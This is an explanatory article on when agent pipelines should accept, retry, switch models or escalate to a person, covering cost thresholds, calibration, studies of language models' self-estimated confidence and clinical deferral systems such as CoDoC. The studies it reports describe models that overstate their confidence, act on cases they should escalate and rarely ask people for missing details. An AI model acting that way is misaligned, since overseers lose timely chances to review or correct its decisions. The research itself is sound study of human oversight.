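# Routing decisions in agent pipelines based on predicted failure of a component model

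## The choice at each step: accept, retry, switch or ask a person

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It takes an action, such as a search or a command, reads the result and then acts again. A pipeline is a series of such steps, carried out by one or more models, in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. An error at any step can spoil everything after it, so the pipeline's designer needs a way to decide at each step whether the output is good enough for later steps to use.

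An agent that handles refunds for a shop might receive an email from a customer whose kettle arrived broken. It extracts the order number from the email, looks up the order in the shop's database, checks the case against the refund policy, refunds the money and sends a short reply. If it misreads a 7 in the order number as a 1 and the database returns another customer's order, the agent checks the policy for the wrong goods and refunds a stranger, even though each later step correctly processes the input it receives.

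After each step, a router (the rule or model that decides what happens next) has four options. It can accept the output and let the pipeline continue, or retry the step with the same model. It can also switch to a different model, usually a stronger and more expensive one, or escalate to a person, who decides or does the step. Papers often call a switch an escalation too, though switching models and asking a person have very different costs.

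Accepting an output adds no immediate expense or delay, but any error in it does its full damage later. A retry adds another model call and some seconds of delay. A switch adds a call to a more expensive model, plus the time that model needs to read what has happened so far. Asking a person adds wages and a wait, perhaps a few minutes if someone is on shift and a whole night if nobody is. It also uses up that person's attention, which is harder to price. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of them probably approve the small requests without reading them.

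### A threshold from costs

The basic rule needs four quantities. Let p be the reliability estimate, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the step is to be right. Let L be the loss from a wrong step. The backup is whoever receives a step that the router does not accept, whether a stronger model or a person; let c be the cost of calling it and b the chance that it gets the step right. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Calling the backup has an expected cost of c + (1 − b)L, because the router pays for the call and the backup may still be wrong. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when (1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − b)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule:

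accept when p ≥ b − c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 5, the threshold for accepting a step is 0.95 if the backup is perfect (b = 1) and 0.85 if it is right 90% of the time (b = 0.9). Accepting a step with p = 0.88 costs 12 on average. Calling the perfect backup would cost 5, so the router should call it. Calling the 90% backup would cost 5 + 10 = 15 on average, so the router should accept the step.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for an agent that can either act or ask a person, assuming the person is a perfect backup. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) covers a fallible backup, where a small model can hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. Its threshold has one more term, for the computing the small model must still do if it carries on. That term raises the threshold early in an answer, when most of the work remains.

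When several backups are available, the router picks the one with the smallest c + (1 − b)L, where c is the backup's cost, b is its success rate and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a stronger model costs 1 and is right 92% of the time, while a person costs 5 and is right 98% of the time. At L = 100, the total is 9 for the model and 7 for the person, so the person is the better backup despite the higher fee. At L = 10, the totals are 1.8 and 5.2, so the model is better. The same formula applies to a retry, but b is then the original model's success rate on steps that already look doubtful, which may be well below its average.

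*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a router for a small model on local hardware, backed by a strong cloud model. The router compares the estimated chance of failure with two thresholds. Below the lower one, it lets the step go ahead. Above the upper one, it gives the step to the cloud model. In between, it allows the small model one check or retry. A cap on retries prevents loops. It is sensible to retry in the middle band, because a retry adds little when a step is almost certainly right and seldom fixes one that is too hard for the model.

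So far we have assumed that b is the same for every step, which is rarely true. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule for a cascade, a sequence of models tried from cheapest to most expensive. The second model is worth calling when its chance of being right on the input exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call, on a scale where an error counts as 1. The first model's confidence is enough to make this decision if the second model's error rate is the same on every input. It can mislead if the second model is a specialist, or if no model or person can get some inputs right. For example, when a customer sends a photograph too blurred for anyone to read, p and b are both low, so calling a more expensive model wastes money. Learning to defer, which trains a system to hand over cases where an expert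 is more likely to be right, starts from the same comparison.

If a person only approves or blocks what the agent proposes, b depends on p. Suppose the reviewer catches and corrects a share k of the wrong steps and never blocks a good one. Review is then worthwhile when (1 − p)kL is greater than c. Anthropic measured something close to k with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time: about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With L = 100 and c = 5, a k of 0.136 makes review worthwhile only for steps with p below about 0.63, and a k of 0.05 never makes it worthwhile. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not guarding their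 own code, so people may well do better on work they care about. The decline over a session still suggests that a router that asks too often makes reviewers less likely to catch wrong steps.

Practical guides tend to add hard rules to the threshold. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks a person when its confidence is low, before any irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and whenever the cost exceeds a set budget. The threshold alone would not send every irreversible action to a person. Such an action has a large L, which pushes the threshold towards b, not towards 1. With L = 10,000, c = 5 and b = 0.9, the agent would take an irreversible step rated 0.93 without asking. The blanket rule makes sense if the designer distrusts the estimate or thinks that b is very close to 1 for such steps. It also need not take much of people's attention.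 In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Researchers in pattern recognition studied the same choice decades earlier, in classifiers that could decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule, which rejects a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this rule with a loss of 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error. The classifier then answers only when the probability of its label is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This is the rule above with b = 1 and c/L = 0.2.

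Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when it is confident enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure it by coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, its average loss on those cases. When answers are simply right or wrong, selective risk is the error rate. For C correct answers and E errors among N cases, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E). If the refund agent reads 100 order numbers and the router accepts 60, of which 57 are right, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%.

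Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains how the agent's overall accuracy determines the curve's ideal shape. Suppose the agent reads 80 of the 100 numbers correctly. With a perfect ordering, the router accepts all 80 before any of the wrong ones, so risk stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then rises to 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. An uninformative estimate gives a flat line at 20%. Real estimates normally fall between the two, and the distance from the ideal curve shows how much a better ordering could still improve the results.

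The curve is also useful to a designer who cannot estimate L, the loss from an error. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared Chow's formulation with two others, one that maximizes coverage under a limit on risk and one that minimizes risk while keeping a minimum coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, a threshold on expected loss, with at most a random choice for cases exactly on the threshold. A firm can therefore set the error rate it will tolerate instead of estimating L. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a method for trained networks. The user sets the risk, and the classifier rejects enough cases to meet it with high probability.

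*READY or Not* (2026) applies this to agents inside companies. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent, plus the cost of a human review multiplied by the share of cases sent to review. The designer looks for the cheapest threshold that reaches a target reliability. Because the agent has already run when the router decides, the threshold doesn't affect its running cost. If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is therefore the one that reaches the target with the fewest reviews.

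### Calibration and discrimination

The choice at each step depends on the quality of the estimate p, which can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. An estimate is well calibrated if its stated success rates match the actual ones, so 80% of the steps rated 80% succeed. It discriminates well if it ranks successes above failures, whatever its absolute level.

Suppose the agent reads ten order numbers and gets eight right. Estimate A gives every step a 0.8 probability of being right. This is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between steps. Estimate B gives 0.6 to each of the eight right steps and 0.5 to each of the two wrong ones. Its probabilities for the right steps are far too low, but it ranks every right step above every wrong one.

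*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual measures of success estimates to agents, and each measure captures a different aspect of their quality. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the estimates into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average estimate and its actual success rate, giving more weight to bins with more estimates. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher estimate, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

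The table gives these measures for the ten steps, along with the total expense at L = 100 and c = 5 with a perfect backup, where the threshold is 0.95.

| Estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cost of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 for every step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 50 |
| B: 0.6 for right steps, 0.5 for wrong ones | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 50 |
| B rescaled: 0.6 becomes 1, 0.5 becomes 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |

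Under both A and B, every step falls below 0.95, so all ten go to the backup at 5 each. A has a slightly better Brier score. But the designer can use past outcomes to rescale B's numbers, and the router then accepts eight steps and sends the other two to the backup. Rescaling can't help A, because its ten numbers are equal and would stay equal.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect on AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. Consistent with this, Rabanser and Papernot found that standard calibration methods do little to close the gap to a perfect ordering. Closing it requires information that can reorder cases, such as features of the input or the outputs of several models. For example, correcting the scores for blurred photographs and typed emails separately could change how those cases rank against each other.

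Calibration still matters when the threshold is derived from costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the estimate. If p is 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.85 works like one of 0.75. The pipeline then accepts a step with a true chance of success of 0.78, at an expected cost of 22, when the fallible backup would have cost 15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* likewise reports that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. A designer who instead sets the threshold from labelled past cases, to meet a target risk or coverage, can tolerate poor calibration because only the order of the scores matters.

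Recent models have improved more in calibration than in discrimination, which is harder to repair. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent after every task how confident it was. Calibration was noticeably better in the newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

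### Where the estimates come from

The simplest source is stated confidence, which comes from asking the model how sure it is, as in that experiment. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and may be only weakly related to the model's actual success rate.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the average or sum of the logarithms of these probabilities serves as a score. The score takes almost no extra computation when the provider exposes the probabilities. But it measures how expected the wording is, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right.

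Agreement between samples needs no such access. The model attempts the step several times, and the score is the share of attempts that match. This requires extra calls and doesn't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

A critic is a separate model that judges whether a step or a run is going wrong. A model can also check its own answer, which costs less than running a critic. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this self-checking with token probabilities, using the model Qwen-7B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with the average token score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was 39.5% with self-checking, 44.4% with the average token score and 37.5% with the summed token score. A designer would have to test the candidate methods on the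 pipeline's own steps.

Outside checks use evidence other than a model's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an order number exists in the database. These checks can be nearly conclusive about what they cover, but they can miss other errors, such as an order number that exists but belongs to someone else.

A router can combine several of these signals. Because a model can be confidently wrong, Shaikh treats raw signals as evidence about success rather than as probabilities, and uses past runs with known outcomes to learn how to convert them into probabilities. *Do I Need the Cloud?* trains small statistical models to predict whether a step will fail, using inputs that include earlier tool errors, repeated actions, empty results and the number of retries left. Its main predictor is the model with the best AUROC and calibration error on validation data.

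## Language models deciding whether to act or escalate

Many agents have no separate router. Before refunding a customer or editing a file, the model itself decides whether to go ahead or ask someone, and nobody may have set a threshold for that decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold that models apply in practice and how well they judge their own accuracy. They then tried to align the models' choices with stated costs.

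The study tested eight models, two from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. The models had to predict real decisions people had made: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each question has two possible answers and a recorded outcome.

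### Two turns and a supplied accuracy

Each case takes two turns of one conversation. In the first, the model reads the case, gives its reasoning in a sentence and makes a prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate the case to a person.

A model that escalates often may be cautious, or it may predict that its answer is likely to be wrong. To separate these explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model information about accuracy. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by their features, on each dataset and put one of its findings into the prompt. A loan prompt might state that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, which means that predicting approval for that group is right 91% of the time. The researchers did this for many groups of cases, usually with 250 cases per condition, and plotted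 each model's escalation rate against accuracy.

All eight models escalated less often as accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers summarized each model's curve by fitting a straight line to it and finding the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. If the person handling escalated cases is always right, the best threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of escalating, so each implicit threshold is optimal for only one cost ratio.

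| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 to 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 to 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right. Model size does not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while in the GPT-5 family the smaller model is more cautious. If a firm upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt, the new agent would act on many cases that the old one sent to a person.

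The single number is a rough summary, because some of the curves rise and fall and the line pools four kinds of task. Escalation also depends on the subject. On a fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of cases, and the accuracy figure had little effect.

### Overconfidence and the cost of a constant bias

The researchers next removed the accuracy figure and used each model's curve to infer its expected accuracy from its escalation rate. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases without the figure, and its curve shows 30% escalation at an accuracy of 85%, it is behaving as if it expected to be right 85% of the time. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions. Because the method infers belief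 from behaviour, if the presence of a statistic itself makes a model escalate less or more often, that effect will look like a mistaken belief.

A model that overstates every probability by a fixed amount effectively lowers its threshold for acting by that amount. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, the best threshold is 0.75, so a model that overstates by 0.10 will act whenever the true probability is above 0.65.

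Suppose escalating a case incurs a loss of 1 and an error incurs a loss of 4. Acting on a case with a true 0.74 chance of success gives an expected loss of 1.04, slightly more than escalating it, while acting on one at 0.65 gives 1.40. The more a model overestimates its chance of success, the more cases it acts on that it should escalate. The added cases are also worse, so the extra loss grows faster than the bias. If true chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best policy has an average loss of 0.75 per case. Overestimating by 0.10 raises this to 0.79 and overestimating by 0.20 raises it to 0.91, compared with 1 for escalating everything. Underestimating by 0.20 also gives 0.91, because the model escalates cases it should act on.

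A designer who knew the bias in a model's self-estimates could cancel it by moving the threshold if it were constant, but real biases seldom are. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. Moving the threshold by two points to match the average bias would not correct either error.

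### Telling the model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold in two ways. They added a sentence to the second turn saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and they let the model reason at greater length. They kept the accuracy figure in the prompt and counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the figure was below 75% or acted when it was above.

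| Change to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The results in the first row are understandable, since the models didn't have the cost ratio. The last row is more worrying because Qwen3.5-9B had both numbers and room to work out the answer, yet still chose wrongly in about a fifth of cases.

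Models responded even less to stated penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They were offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the top penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The researchers then used a rule that answered only when the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify the risk of the penalty. GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The rule removed most of the loss, but the score was still below the 0 that abstaining on every question would have earned, because the model's stated confidence was inflated.

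A high abstention rate can also mislead. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked small open models factual questions and told them how sure they had to be before answering. At a 75% threshold, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models' choices barely changed even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. So if an agent asks for help more often after a designer adds "you may ask a person" to its prompt, that is little evidence that it weighs the costs.

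Language models seem to use their confidence in these choices but apply a given threshold poorly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Strengthening the pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and weakening it made the model abstain more. The larger models in the study also responded when told to use a different threshold, but not accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

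Written warnings help to a similar, limited degree. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, ran Qwen3.5-9B on invented cases of clinic paperwork and patient messages. With neutral instructions, the model missed 48% of the escalations that the benchmark required. A checklist of risks, with a warning that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones, cut this to 32%. The model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the cases with complete and consistent information. It often noticed a problem but asked a clarifying question when it should have called a clinician. One author wrote the reference answers and no clinicians reviewed them, so some of the misses may be matters of opinion.

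### Fine-tuning on the cost arithmetic

Fine-tuning worked far better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that follow a fixed template: read the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. The training cases covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50.

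The tuned model made the right choice in 100% of test cases for almost every combination of dataset and wording. The lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with a different wording of the costs. It also scored 100% on the film task, which was not used in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

The procedure needs an accuracy figure, which the decision tree had supplied. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

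Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. Any made-up accuracy estimate between 50% and 95% leads it to escalate at a cost ratio of 20, where the threshold is 95%, and to act at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%. Both choices are usually right. The decision depends on the model's real accuracy only at ratios near 4, where it chose correctly in just 48% to 68% of cases. The model had learned the cost arithmetic but nothing about when its own predictions fail, so in a working pipeline someone still has to provide its real accuracy.

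### Confidence before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark before attempting it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not silently solve a task before giving their estimate.

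Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still rank tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance, so a router can use their estimates after rescaling them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success. Claude models were an exception because their overconfidence fell steadily as their general ability rose, though most of them ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

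The second experiment added money by having the model play a contractor who receives nine offers in a row, each for one coding task, and earns $1 for correct code or loses $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It saw the result of every contract it took. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. It would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every offer or declining every offer, and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the tasks it could solve.

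Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier after its early losses, accepted about half the offers from the fifth one on, and made a growing profit. It earned more because it stopped accepting the offers it already rated lowest, not because it got better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 had similar losses but changed almost nothing and earned about zero.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions fitted the stated probabilities. For each level of past earnings they looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and it accounted for nearly all the choices. The cut-offs show how heavily the models weigh a loss. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so with earnings of w and a utility u:

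p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a cut-off of 0.7 at zero earnings gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were still worse than the best available.

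This seems inconsistent with the behavior of the models that ignored penalties of 100 points. Two details of the contract experiment probably explain much of the difference. The model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The stakes were always a dollar each way, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would move its cut-off when errors became more expensive.

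### Confidence during a run

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues that take many actions to fix. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agent learned more about the problem.

As runs progressed, all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning got better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. The Claude Sonnet models improved over the first few calls but ended up worse than they had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but by late in the run it was similar for both. Several Sonnet models were again able to separate successes from failures when asked to review the finished work. Models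 with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it. The best time for a router to read an agent's confidence therefore depends on the model, and a rule tuned on one family may fail on another.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested the same idea with newer models on 100 harder coding tasks. Here the judge was a second agent built on the same model as the first. When reviewing finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success, but the true rate was 22%. The Sonnet models had grown more confident during a run, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, when the true success rate was 27%. The estimate fell on successful runs as well as failed ones, so the drop was of little use for predicting failure. It may have fallen because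 the prompt asked the judge to look for signs of confusion.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave better calibrated estimates than asking whether the patch was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, and simply rescaling the confidence estimates from the ordinary review reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered confidence more on bad patches, which rescaling cannot do, but this could be due to chance because there were only 100 tasks.

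Sometimes an agent should escalate because it lacks a fact that no stronger model could supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made vague several necessary details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. They gave the agent a tool for asking a person, played by another model, about those details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% when it had all the details from the start and 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%, mostly because it rarely asked. An agent that doesn't notice a gap will probably also report high confidence.

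Training can improve a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. The main reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.79, while stating 0.9 gives 0.43. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the estimates in the first few steps ranked runs somewhat better than before. Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained hard, so the trained estimate is more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task at the start than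 whether to abandon an attempt and retry.

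## Clinical screening: sending cases to a doctor

Deciding whether to escalate a case requires knowing whether the person would do better on it than the model, and even a good estimate of the model's confidence doesn't show that. Medical image reading is a good place to study this comparison because hospital archives often hold the model's score, the doctor's opinion and the eventual biopsy result for the same patient.

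Learning to defer builds that comparison into the router's training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the model and the expert together with one system loss. If an error costs 1, the loss is the average over all cases of

1(h(x) ≠ y) when the model decides, and 1(m ≠ y) + c(x) when the doctor decides.

Here x is the image, y is the true diagnosis, h(x) is the model's answer, m is the doctor's answer and c(x) is the cost of asking the doctor. The expression 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

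The best rule is the cost threshold for accepting a step, applied to one image at a time. If p(x) is the model's chance of being right on this image and b(x) is the doctor's, the router should defer when

b(x) − c(x) > p(x).

Here b can vary from case to case, whereas Chow's rule covers the special case in which it is constant.

As with the refund agent's blurred photographs, a model's low confidence alone does not justify asking a doctor. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide even when its confidence is low. The table uses invented numbers for a similar case, with a penalty of 0.05 for asking the doctor.

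| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Doctor less cost | Who decides if the router asks below 0.80 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | Model | Model |
| Dark mole with a ragged edge | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Doctor | Doctor |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Doctor | Model |
| Rash the doctor knows well | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Model | Doctor |

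With 100 cases of each kind, the model alone makes 75 errors and the doctor alone makes 54. The confidence threshold sends 200 cases to the doctor and leaves 63 errors. The best rule also sends 200 cases but leaves 43 errors. The difference comes entirely from accounting for which kinds of cases the doctor judges well.

In practice the router has to estimate b(x) from the model's inputs, while the doctor may also have the patient's history or further tests. The router can therefore rate two images as equally hard even when the history would settle the diagnosis for only one of them.

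### Training a router around its expert

Madras and colleagues introduced the name "learning to defer" and trained a network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of passing the case on. They tested it with simulated decision-makers, including some who were biased or inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag later found that their version of this training method learned never to defer in image experiments, because the model's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

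The system loss is hard to train on because it counts errors. A tiny change to a network's weights usually changes none of its answers, so the count can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weights. Researchers therefore replace the system loss with a smooth function called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is called consistent if minimizing it perfectly, with no limit on what the network can represent, leads to the same decisions as minimizing the system loss.

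Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate by treating "ask the doctor" as one more class beside the diagnoses. The network spreads its probability q over all the classes, and each training case contributes

−log q(y) − 1(m = y) · log q(ask).

The first term rewards probability on the true diagnosis. The second rewards probability on asking, but only in cases the doctor got right. At the minimum, the network's top diagnosis gets p/(1 + b) and asking gets b/(1 + b). For the ragged mole that is 0.70/1.92 = 0.36 against 0.92/1.92 = 0.48, so the router asks. Because both numbers have the same divisor, comparing them amounts to comparing p with b. (A cost of asking can be built into a more general form of the loss.)

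A designer could instead train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the doctor is right, then compare their confidence. This also works with unlimited data and flexible models, but a small model trained on every case uses some of its capacity on cases the doctor will handle anyway. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with simple linear models, training the two parts together raised the system's accuracy by 6.4 points on average. On a set of small photographs with only 2,000 training examples, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. The two approaches did about equally well at classifying offensive tweets, so joint training seems to matter most when data or model capacity is limited.

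Training the model and the router together, which researchers call the one-stage setting, is often impossible because the model belongs to someone else. In the two-stage setting, the model is already fixed and only the router is trained. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting with several experts, each with its own fee. The optimal router sends each case to the model or expert with the lowest sum of expected error and fee. In the melanoma example, a biopsy could be a third option that is expensive but nearly always right.

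Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) closed a gap in the theory for both settings. Consistency assumes that the network can represent any function, which no real network can. Even when a given network can represent a router that makes no errors, training with the earlier surrogates could miss it. Mao and colleagues constructed surrogates for several experts whose exact minimizer is error-free in that situation, though the two-stage version needs extra assumptions when there are more than two experts. These results do not establish how many past cases a hospital must label to train a good router.

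### CoDoC: learning when to trust a score

The best-known clinical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022) describes the system and appeared in Nature Medicine the following year. In this two-stage system, the diagnostic model stays locked, and the router receives only the model's disease score for each image.

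CoDoC learns from past cases, using the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient had the disease. For breast cancer, biopsies and follow-up establish this last fact. From this data, CoDoC estimates how scores are distributed among sick and healthy patients, separately for those the clinicians judged correctly and incorrectly. It can then work out, for any score, whether the clinicians or the model did better on past cases with similar scores. The user chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better by that weighting.

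Screening data contain very few cancers, so many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well and may do badly on new ones. CoDoC smooths the distributions by counting each case towards neighbouring scores too, which singles out one choice of cut-offs. Smoothing made no difference on the large datasets but helped on a small American one.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

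| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned to catch cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

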